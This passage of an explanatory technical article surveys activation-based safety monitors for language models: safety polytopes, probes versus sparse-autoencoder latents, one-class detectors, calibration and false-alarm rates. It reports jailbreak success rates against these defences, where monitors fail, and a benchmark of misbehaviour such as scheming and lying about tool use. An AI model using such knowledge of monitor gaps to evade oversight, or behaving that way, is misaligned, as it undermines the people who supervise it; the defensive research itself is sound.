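| Safe | 2 | 2.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Unsafe, assigned to facet 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, assigned to facet 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The first two examples are already on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, so training keeps adjusting the facet and the encoder.

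People can name some of the facets after training. The researchers trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 question-and-answer texts in 14 categories of harm, without using the category labels. One facet responded strongly to kidnapping, another mainly to sexual content and a third to bullying. Many others rarely responded.

When an activation falls outside the polytope, a correction step looks for the nearest one inside:

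minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to φ_k · f(h′) ≤ ξ_k for every k

The expression ‖h′ − h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries of h. Finding the exact h′ would be slow, so the researchers take 100 small steps on an approximate version of the problem that penalises activations outside the boundary. The corrected activation may therefore still be slightly outside. The model then continues from h′ to produce its next token.

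### How well the polytope worked

Chen and colleagues tested three fairly small models against nine kinds of attack. Eight came from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests: direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and six automated searches for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals (GCG, GBDA, AutoPrompt, PEZ, UAT and AutoDAN). The ninth, called Adaptive Attack, used requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. For each model, they trained the polytope on the three most successful HarmBench attacks and tested it on all nine. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

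| Model | Attack success, before and after | MMLU, before and after | Accuracy of polytope | Accuracy of plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92%, 0.26% | 45.8%, 45.7% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77%, 3.25% | 63.4%, 63.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57%, 11.81% | 52.7%, 52.7% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The average for Qwen2-1.5B doesn't show how much the results differed between attacks. Adaptive Attack succeeded every time with or without the polytope, while the average success rate of the other eight attacks fell from about 18.5% to 0.8%. On Ministral-8B, Adaptive Attack still succeeded 14% of the time with the polytope.

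The correction made Ministral-8B's output incoherent under many attacks. Incoherent output counts as a failed attack, so this may explain some of the model's improvement. MMLU scores would not show the problem, because MMLU questions contain no attacks.

One variant of the defence replaces the next token with "Sorry" whenever an activation is flagged, instead of correcting the activation. It stopped nearly every attack on Ministral-8B, but the model's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The boundary must have flagged many harmless exam questions. Those false alarms had not lowered the score when activations were only corrected, because the corrections were too small to spoil the answers. A developer who wants to block or log violations therefore needs to measure the boundary's false-positive rate directly, rather than rely on an unchanged exam score after correction.

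The last two columns of the table compare the polytope with an ordinary neural network of about the same size, trained on the same safe and unsafe examples. The plain network classified better in all three models but was much worse at guiding corrections. On Llama2-7B, GCG succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 27.1% with corrections based on the plain network and 0.4% with the polytope. Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's advantage to its geometry. A plausible explanation is that a classifier only has to put examples on the correct side of the boundary, whereas a correction follows the boundary's slope, which has to lead somewhere safe. A builder who only needs to detect unsafe activity might do better with the plain network.

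The concept encoder made a large difference in one model, Ministral-8B. Across seven HarmBench attacks, the average success rate was 1.7% with the encoder and 51.5% without it. Qwen2-1.5B resisted attacks equally well without the encoder.

### Fewer facets and a different shape

The builder of a polytope must choose how many facets to use. Defence improved as facets were added, up to about 20 for Llama2-7B and 30 for the other two models. The 2026 successor, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trains a separate set of facets for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories and replaces the concept encoder with an SAE. It then sorts the unsafe examples into clusters and starts one facet from each cluster.

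With this method, two facets were enough for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95–99%. In the older Qwen2-1.5B, starting from random directions had required 5 to 25 facets per category. Two facets are far easier to tune and inspect, but using so few sometimes lowered accuracy in the smaller model, as in the child abuse category, where it fell from 93.1% to 83.3%.

The successor also tests cones in place of flat facets. Each cone has a tip, an axis and an adjustable opening, and surrounds a cluster of unsafe examples. Anything outside every cone counts as safe, so these cones mark unsafe regions, unlike the cones of permitted directions described earlier. A cone that opens to 90 degrees from its axis is a flat facet. In a single detector trained on all 14 categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat facets 94.0%. The cones' shape may explain little of the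 difference, because the study attributes the flat facets' lower score to their directions having unequal lengths, which the cones correct for.

A more practical test used 482 harmful and helpful prompts on Qwen2-1.5B. Adding the flat polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. A text classifier from NVIDIA, applied to the model's output, blocked 83.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 95.5% of the helpful ones. The polytope's clearest advantage was speed, since each check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for the classifier. The study did not measure resistance to jailbreaks or performance on MMLU.

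### Are these regions permissions?

Chen and colleagues call their polytope an explicit safe set. Whether it works as a permission depends on how it treats activations unlike any in its training data. Unsafe examples determine what each facet excludes, and safe examples move the facets outward so that the polytope includes them. The training objective doesn't reward excluding regions where there were no unsafe examples.

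Suppose the bank's polytope has one facet for malware and one for threats, each with a limit of 1, and that the third entry of f, which neither facet uses, represents posing as the tax office. An activation with f = (0, 0, 50) satisfies both facets, although it is far stronger than anything the builder has seen. The cones would also let it through unless it fell inside one of them, so both methods are blocklists, even if their boundaries are carefully drawn.

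The theory behind the polytope started out closer to an allowlist. It builds on work by Lindner and others on robots and similar agents, which permits only mixtures of behaviors known to be safe. For activations, the equivalent region would be the smallest convex shape containing all the safe examples, and anything unlike them would fall outside. But the time needed to compute that shape from N examples grows roughly as N raised to half the number of dimensions, or N²⁰⁴⁸ for an activation with 4,096 numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore separated safe examples from unsafe ones instead, which made the method practical but meant that it permitted activations by default rather than refusing them.

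The original shape, like a cone with few directions, would probably have been too strict anyway, because almost every new harmless activation would fall at least slightly outside it. Detectors that need no unsafe examples have to draw a looser boundary around the safe examples.

The polytope generalises to some attacks outside its training data. For Ministral-8B, it was trained on the three strongest HarmBench attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and GBDA, but it also reduced the success rate of AutoPrompt from 48.3% to 2.8% and of human-written jailbreaks from 39.4% to 1.2%. However, HarmBench uses the same list of harmful requests for its different attacks, so these are mostly new ways of asking for familiar harms. A better test would leave one BeaverTails category, such as financial crime, out of the training data and measure how much of it the boundary catches. The 2026 successor leaves detecting new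 types of harm to future work.

Activation capping is closer to a permission because it excludes unfamiliar characters by default, but it does so along only one direction. Lu and colleagues found that models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but the harmful requests they tested were mostly ones that the models already refuse when nobody assigns them a role. A model could still write a fraudulent letter in the calm, professional manner of an assistant, which the cap isn't designed to prevent. For the bank, learned boundaries of either type make sense as extra restrictions inside an allowed region, but they shouldn't define that region on their own.

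### Probes or latents for concepts with labels

A builder who wants to limit a specific concept can detect it with a probe on the raw activations or with latents from an SAE. If labelled examples are available, the evidence favours probes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline made the front page. To build each SAE probe, they found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on those. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved the final result when the method was chosen by its performance on validation data. On average it didn't, and with plenty of balanced data, performance fell slightly.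 SAE probes also gave no average advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

An earlier comparison, more favourable to SAE probes, had combined latents across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too.

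Latents also often did worse when the inputs changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. A ban on that latent would have no effect when a user wrote in French. Ordinary probes can also fail on new inputs, but they generally did better in these tests.

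The automatic labels were unreliable too. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A builder who relied on that label to permit academic citations could permit the Italy latent by accident.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the weaker detection to reconstruction error, which leaves a classifier that uses only the latents with less information. They also discuss a comparison across 500 concepts in which simple methods again beat SAEs. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, but note that newer studies report better SAE results on known concepts, especially when cost matters. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows the same gap in a physics model that analyses neutrino detections. A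 linear probe predicted one kind of error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' tests for it.

Latents did help in one case where the labels were bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found that many sentences marked as grammatical in a well-known dataset were ungrammatical. On these mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels, possibly because SAE training had never used those labels. A builder who doubts the labels in the training data can therefore check them against a latent.

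*Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that learns more similar dictionaries from one training run to the next, which may reduce the work of rewriting a permitted list after retraining. Using only one or five latents, the method performed close to the best SAEs on the same 113 tasks, but that still leaves it behind ordinary probes.

Companies already use probes to detect known kinds of misuse. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each developed systems in which probes that need little compute screen the traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model for review. Anthropic's probes read all of the model's layers and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer as the model processes the user's input and cover cyberattacks, where existing jailbreaks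 still succeeded more than 1% of the time.

For the pharmacy assistant, this suggests training probes for "poisoning a person", "refusing", "warning" and "emergency care", with labelled examples in every language its customers use. The builder can then run the SAE on conversations that pass all the probes and read the texts behind any unexpectedly active latents. This may reveal a missed concept that needs its own probe.

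## Learning the region from permitted examples alone

A one-class detector is the learned boundary closest to an allowlist. It needs only permitted examples, whereas probes and polytopes also learn from unsafe ones. The builder records the model's activations on many harmless requests and fits a description of them. The detector then flags any new activation that differs too much from that description.

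### Distance from ordinary activity

A one-class detector scores how unusual each activation is. The builder then scores permitted examples that were not used to fit the detector and sets the threshold at, say, the value that 5% of them exceed.

The classic score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation h lies from the average permitted activation μ, relative to how much permitted activations normally vary:

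D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers that average zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in straight-line distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because a value of 2 is ordinary for the first number and very unusual for the second.

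Detectors of this kind have performed poorly in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Suppose all 4,096 numbers in an activation vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a permitted activation from the mean is then about 4,096, give or take 91. If a fraud moves the activation by five standard deviations in one direction, it adds only about 25, which is well within the ordinary variation. With 20 dimensions, the squared distance would be about 20, give or take 6, and the extra 25 would be obvious.

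The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million separate entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. Builders usually add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible.

### The masked detector

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that activations are much simpler than their thousands of dimensions suggest. An activation typically uses only about 100 of an SAE's 16,384 latents, and similar activations use mostly the same ones, a property the researchers call local sparsity. They grouped similar activations into clusters and examined the latents most often active in each. In a typical cluster, 18 to 41 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in those latents, depending on the model. A detector that compares an activation only with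 its neighbours may therefore need to handle dozens of dimensions instead of thousands.

Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Run the model on each permitted request and record the activation at one layer for the last token of its reply.
2. Encode each activation with an SAE trained on the same permitted activations.
3. Sort the encoded activations into between 50 and 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for a set number of centres such that every example is close to one of them. Each centre is the average of the examples in its cluster.
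4. Count how often each latent is active across all the permitted examples and keep the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
5. For a new reply, find the nearest centre μ_c using all the latents. Then add up the differences from that centre over the masked latents only: s = Σ |z_j − μ_c,j| for every j in the mask.
6. Flag the reply if s is above the threshold τ.

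For example, a dictionary might have four latents: payments, courtesy, arithmetic and poisons. The first three are common in the bank's permitted examples and make up the mask. The cluster for questions about payments is centred at (3, 1, 1, 0), and the cluster for small talk is centred at (0, 3, 0, 0). The threshold is 2.

| Latents in the new reply | Nearest centre | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
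| (3.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | payments | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 | pass |
| (7, 1, 1, 0) | payments | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | flag |
| (3, 1, 1, 4) | payments | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | pass |

The second reply fails because it activates a familiar latent too strongly, though it uses no unfamiliar ones. The third passes despite strongly activating "poisons", because the score leaves out that latent, which is rare in the permitted examples. A list of permitted latents without maximum strengths would instead stop the third reply and pass the second.

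Ignoring rare latents did little harm in the experiments. When Chen and colleagues also scored replies on all 16,384 latents, the AUROC barely changed on four of their six models and fell on the two largest, from 0.900 to 0.781 and from 0.856 to 0.766. It probably fell because small, random activity in thousands of latents adds up and drowns out the useful signal.

How strongly latents activate seems to matter more than which ones are active. Within each cluster, the researchers compared the masked latents that were active in most safe replies with those active in most unsafe ones. The two sets had a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. Anyone who writes a permitted list by hand should therefore consider setting a maximum activation, and perhaps a minimum, for each common latent.

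A second version, LearnedMask-LoRA, is closer to an allowlist. It learns a separate mask for each cluster, rebuilds the activation from the masked latents alone, and uses the size of the part it fails to rebuild as its score. On four of the models, it also makes small adjustments to the SAE for each cluster. The third reply would probably fail under this score, because the cluster's permitted latents could not rebuild the part of the activation that represents poisons. Fitting this version takes about an hour on one older graphics processor, compared with ten minutes for the simpler version.

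### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples per model. These included school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions, along with harmless examples from the safety benchmarks and the model's own correct refusals of attacks. Without the refusals, a model that recognised and declined a harmful request might look unusual. The researchers fitted the detectors to 80% of the examples and kept the rest for testing.

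The unsafe test examples were harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and eight kinds of HarmBench attack. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-positive rate, both averaged over the three sources. The mixture is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the permitted activations as several overlapping clouds, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single cloud. The last column shows results for a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples.

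| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762, 28.7% | 0.794, 35.9% | 0.756, 26.4% | 0.780, 34.3% | 0.982, 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.896, 68.5% | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.881, 66.4% | 0.993, 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.912, 45.0% | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.906, 38.1% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.917, 58.1% | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.942, 63.9% | 0.993, 95.7% |
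| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.919, 71.9% | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.925, 72.5% | 0.990, 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.904, 64.2% | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.861, 62.4% | 0.983, 94.2% |

Detection without any unsafe examples works to some extent, at least in the larger models. The best one-class method trails the probe by only about 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC on each of the five larger models, but the gap is much bigger at a realistic threshold, where the probe catches twice as many unsafe replies on LLaMA3 as any one-class method. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic, so the detection rate at a realistic threshold is more useful to an operator.

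The evidence that local sparsity explains these results is mixed. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations uses no SAE, clusters or mask, yet its average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.893, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two new detectors. Giving each cluster its own frequency mask, which seems more faithful to local structure, lowered the average for FreqMask-KM to 0.790. On the other hand, two older methods that train a neural network to place permitted examples close together did badly, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.71, so high dimension does cause some one-class detectors to fail, though apparently not the simple ones.

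The claim that these detectors need no unsafe data also needs qualifying, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. Both settings greatly affected the scores. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, a mask of 50 latents scored 0.378, which is worse than guessing, while a mask of 200 scored 0.915. An operator with only permitted examples would have no obvious way to find the good settings.

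### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal one, built in the same way from unlimited safe data, and limits how often the two disagree:

share of safe inputs on which they disagree ≤ η + L(ρ + sampling error)

Here η is the share of safe inputs that the fitted detector assigns to the wrong cluster, ρ is the error that wrong assignments introduce into the centres, and L measures how many safe scores lie close to the threshold. If the K clusters are about equal in size, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to √(Ks/n), where n is the number of safe examples and s is the largest number of masked latents that vary within any one cluster. The total number of latents does not appear in this sampling-error term.

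The size of the dictionary appears in a condition for choosing the right mask, but only through its logarithm. With a 95% guarantee, making the dictionary eight times larger, from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, requires only about 15% more examples.

The same condition requires far more examples when the gap in frequency between the last latent in the mask and the first one left out is small. The guarantee needs about 45,000 examples for a gap of five percentage points and 1.1 million for a gap of one point, which is over five times as many as the researchers had. With a mask of 400 latents, the gaps between neighbours in the ranking can average at most a quarter of a point, so the guarantee probably does not apply to the larger masks in the experiments. The detector may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

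The theorem takes the SAE as given and assumes that its training data were separate from the n examples, but in the experiments both sets came from the same pool. Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that η and ρ are small. Most importantly, it covers only how accurately the detector learns the region of safe activity. Whether unsafe activity falls outside that region depends on the unsafe inputs, and the researchers state that local sparsity alone cannot determine this.

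### Harmless inputs from new domains

In the tests above, the harmless examples resembled those used for fitting, but real users also send harmless text that does not. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested two kinds of harmless text absent from the safe set: 10,042 exercises in completing descriptions of everyday situations, from the HellaSwag benchmark, and 43,835 conversations in which people ask an assistant for ordinary help.

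FreqMask-KM performed very poorly. The false-positive rates in this table are for new harmless text, at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless text.

| Model | AUROC before calibration | AUROC after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
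| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

On three of the six models, the uncalibrated AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. It had learned which text was familiar, and ordinary requests for help were less familiar than hateful language or jailbreaks. The main drawback of an allowlist is that it flags harmless text that is unfamiliar, and here this happened often enough to make the detector useless on most of the models.

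The "after" columns show the effect of a calibration with a small number of labelled examples. The researchers took 1% of the unsafe examples, or roughly 3,100, and 1% of the new harmless ones, or roughly 540, together with half of the held-out safe ones. For each cluster c, they used these to fit two numbers that adjust the score:

new score = a_c × s + b_c

If a cluster has few labelled examples, its pair of values stays close to the pair fitted to all the clusters together. The SAE, the centres and the mask don't change.

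This helps partly because a single threshold fits the clusters poorly. On LLaMA3, the original threshold was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, so it flagged none of their safe replies. In another seven clusters, it flagged more than half of the safe replies.

The other reason is that unsafe text and new harmless text concentrate in different clusters. Two to nine clusters held half of all the unsafe examples, and one to three held half of the new harmless ones. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model. The calibration can therefore raise scores in the first group and lower them in the second.

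But the calibration examples came from the same two new domains as the harmless test examples, so the results show only that an operator can repair the detector for a new domain after finding some examples of it. The uncalibrated results are the better guide to how the detector would perform on a third new domain.

### Is a calibrated detector still an allowlist?

Unlike a pure allowlist, which depends only on what the builder permits, the calibrated detector also depends on labelled harm. It can use a negative value of a_c, which makes replies close to the centre of a cluster count as more dangerous than replies far away. In such a cluster, the rule no longer measures distance from permitted activity. The result is better described as a small supervised classifier built on a map of permitted activity. A supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 in the same comparison, close to the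 calibrated detector's 0.962 to 0.986.

For a bank, knowing which harms the detector can still catch matters more than whether it learned from permitted examples alone. The calibrated detector may recognise the harms in its labelled sample very well but classify a new kind of fraud as harmless because it falls into a cluster that the calibration has given less weight.

Adding only harmless examples avoids this problem because it can only widen what is permitted. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show how well that can work in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model (a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe) on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. They then added a score based on the Mahalanobis distance from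 safe conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour, and the combination caught 44.8%.

The combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples used to compute the distance, the false-positive rate fell to 7.6% and the detection rate stayed at 44.8%. This fix required no new unsafe data, although the guard model that produced the activations had already been trained on unsafe data.

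Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Together with the guard model, it caught 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. For an operator who can't anticipate every new kind of harmless text, perplexity seems a better choice than the Mahalanobis distance, which caught only slightly more. Even the best combination caught less than 2% of the insecure code.

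Chen and colleagues advise against using a detector like theirs on its own. They worry that an operator tired of false alarms will loosen the threshold and so miss more real harm. They warn that if traffic is stable, using the detector without calibration or a similar safeguard could lead to worse outcomes than using a well-calibrated supervised classifier.

### Rare harms and many false alarms

False alarms are a bigger burden when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and FreqMask-KM performs as it did on LLaMA3, with about 46% detection at a 5% false-positive rate. The service would catch about 46 unsafe requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 safe ones.

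| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe requests | 46 | 54 |
| 99,900 harmless requests | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Less than 1% of the 5,041 flagged requests are unsafe, so a reviewer would read about 110 of them for every unsafe one. More than half of the unsafe requests would not be flagged.

Even these figures are optimistic, for two reasons. The 46% is an average that weights the three sources of unsafe examples equally. When Chen and colleagues pooled all the unsafe examples, the same detector caught 13.7% at the same false-positive rate, which would be about 14 of the 100. The table's false-alarm count also holds only if every harmless request is of a familiar kind. If a fifth came from new domains like the two in the study, false alarms would rise to about 7,100, or to about 20,600 at the rate measured for Qwen3.

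Calibration improves the first row much more than the second. On LLaMA3, it raised detection on the pooled examples to 91.3%, but the threshold still flags 5% of familiar harmless requests. Any detector set at 5%, including the supervised probe, would have this problem.

A service that wants to block requests automatically needs a far lower false-positive rate. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) set their thresholds so that no more than 0.1% of the harmless inputs in their validation data raised an alarm, which would mean about 100 false alarms here. On new text, the false-positive rate for one model was 0.5%. They found that operators had to reset the threshold for each model and kind of input. Their detector isn't a one-class detector, because it compares each input with its nearest neighbours among labelled harmless and malicious examples.

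A detector with a 5% false-positive rate is best used as a first filter, like the probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to screen traffic before a language model checks it. The language model would then check about 5,000 of every 100,000 requests, but it would not check any unsafe requests that the filter missed.

### Other signs of unfamiliar activity

FreqMask-KM looks for familiar latents at unusual strengths. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look for unusual latents and for activity that the SAE can't rebuild. Their "energy score" for an activation is

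F = ‖h − ĥ‖² / m + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where m is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. A latent that is active half the time has a weight of zero, while one active once in a thousand examples has a weight of 6.9. If "poisons" were that rare, the third reply in the earlier example would gain 27.6 points for a latent that the mask ignores.

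To test the idea on text that was certainly unfamiliar, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When every word contained a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, they picked the 100 latents most associated with successful jailbreaks. Successful attempts activated 10.2 of these on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. Some of that difference comes from how they picked the latents, but successful jailbreaks also activated more latents overall.

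The experiment with typos shows the usual weakness, which is that harmless input, such as a message from a customer who types badly, can be flagged because it is unfamiliar. On the stories with typos, the energy score had almost no correlation with the Mahalanobis distance, so they apparently detect different kinds of unfamiliarity. Suresh and colleagues also used latents to train a model back towards familiar activity, which enforces a region instead of just monitoring it.

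Research on image classifiers helps explain why some unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect than others. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) found that when a classifier mistakes an unknown object for a plant pot, for example, the image activates the main plant-pot latents, but more weakly and less selectively than a real plant pot does. As in the language models, the inputs differed more in how strongly they activated the latents than in which latents they activated.

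That difference shrinks as unknown objects more closely resemble known ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared each image's latents with the average latents for its predicted class, at several layers. With one classifier, the average AUROC over eight collections of unfamiliar images was 0.924. It was 0.986 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the classifier's usual photographs, but only 0.726 for the hardest collection, whose objects closely resemble familiar ones. Chen and colleagues used only one layer, but in this study using several layers worked better than using the last one alone.

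*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduces a score for these close cases. For each class, the method takes the 16 latents that respond most strongly and calculates a Mahalanobis distance using only their directions. With 16 dimensions, a class needs few examples for a reliable covariance matrix. Adding the score to 18 existing detectors improved all of them on closely related images, for all seven classifiers tested. A score built from 16 random latents gave essentially no improvement. The gains were modest. With one classifier, the best combination reached an AUROC of about 0.81, and Shin and Kim recommend the score only as an addition to another detector.

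For the bank, a request for bomb-making instructions is like the handwritten digits. A fraudulent payment reminder is like the objects that closely resemble familiar ones, because it has the same subject, tone and layout as thousands of permitted letters. A one-class detector that catches the bomb-making request may still miss the fraudulent reminder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that SAE training only rewards rebuilding the activations in its training data, so it does not guarantee sensible behaviour in such cases. The bank should therefore test the detector on pairs of letters that differ only in whether they are honest.

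## Checking how much the dictionary leaves out

A blocklist needs latents only for the concepts it bans, and its builder can look for those one at a time. An allowlist is meant to stop even the concepts its builder did not think of, which works only if the dictionary has latents for them too. If the bank's dictionary has no latent for posing as the tax office, the builder can neither permit nor exclude that concept, and it may pass unnoticed in the reconstruction error or as a mixture of permitted latents.

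Gaps can also cause false alarms. If no latent responds to mortgages, a question about a mortgage may activate the nearest latent, such as one for property auctions, which nobody thought to permit.

### Four measures of completeness

Researchers use several measures of how much a dictionary captures, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a good score can hide |
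|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average activation | missing features that are rare or weak |
| Change in loss | replace h with ĥ while the model runs, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token | missing features that seldom affect the next token |
| Concept coverage | list known concepts and look for a latent that detects each one | any concept not on the list |
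| Feature recovery | compare the latents' directions with the true features | latents that point the right way but stay silent when they should respond |

The last measure requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a real language model, so researchers can use it only on artificial data.

Variance explained is a poor measure of whether a dictionary covers rare concepts. Suppose an activation typically contains 20 features at strength 1, and ignore the interference between them. A feature that appears on one token in 100,000 then contributes about 0.00005% of the variance. If a dictionary lacked 10,000 such features, its variance explained would be only half a percentage point lower.

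The first two measures can also give conflicting results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries trained for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation. In layers 2 to 4 of the smallest model, the dictionaries still explained a substantial share of the variance, but using their reconstructions worsened the model's predictions much more than in the first two layers.

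Board games are useful for measuring concept coverage because the full state of the board is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a model trained on records of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for coverage of the board's properties, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The model represented the board almost completely, but even the best dictionaries had no good latent for many of the board's properties.

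### Which concepts get a latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes the best-known coverage test on a production model. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active at the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations picked out the concept specifically. The explanation "physicists, especially Feynman" would just pass, but "physicists such as Feynman" would fail.

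Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million.

How often a concept appeared in text largely determined whether it had a latent. The researchers counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data, with 100 to 200 names in each group. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

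| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never responded | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once per 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about once per 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The counts are rough because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. A concept without its own latent may still appear as a combination of broader latents, as New York City did. But permitting those broader latents would permit the concept too.

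The dictionaries that most builders could use today are much smaller. Those from He and colleagues have 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and the millions in their paper's title are the total across layers. If the 2024 rule holds for them, a concept must appear about once in 65,000 tokens, or roughly once in a short book, to have an even chance of being included. Shi and colleagues describe a larger dictionary from Anthropic in 2025, with 10 million latents, but these covered all 18 layers of a model. Most dictionaries are smaller than this partly because training them takes a lot of computing power. Training one open collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

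### A test with known features

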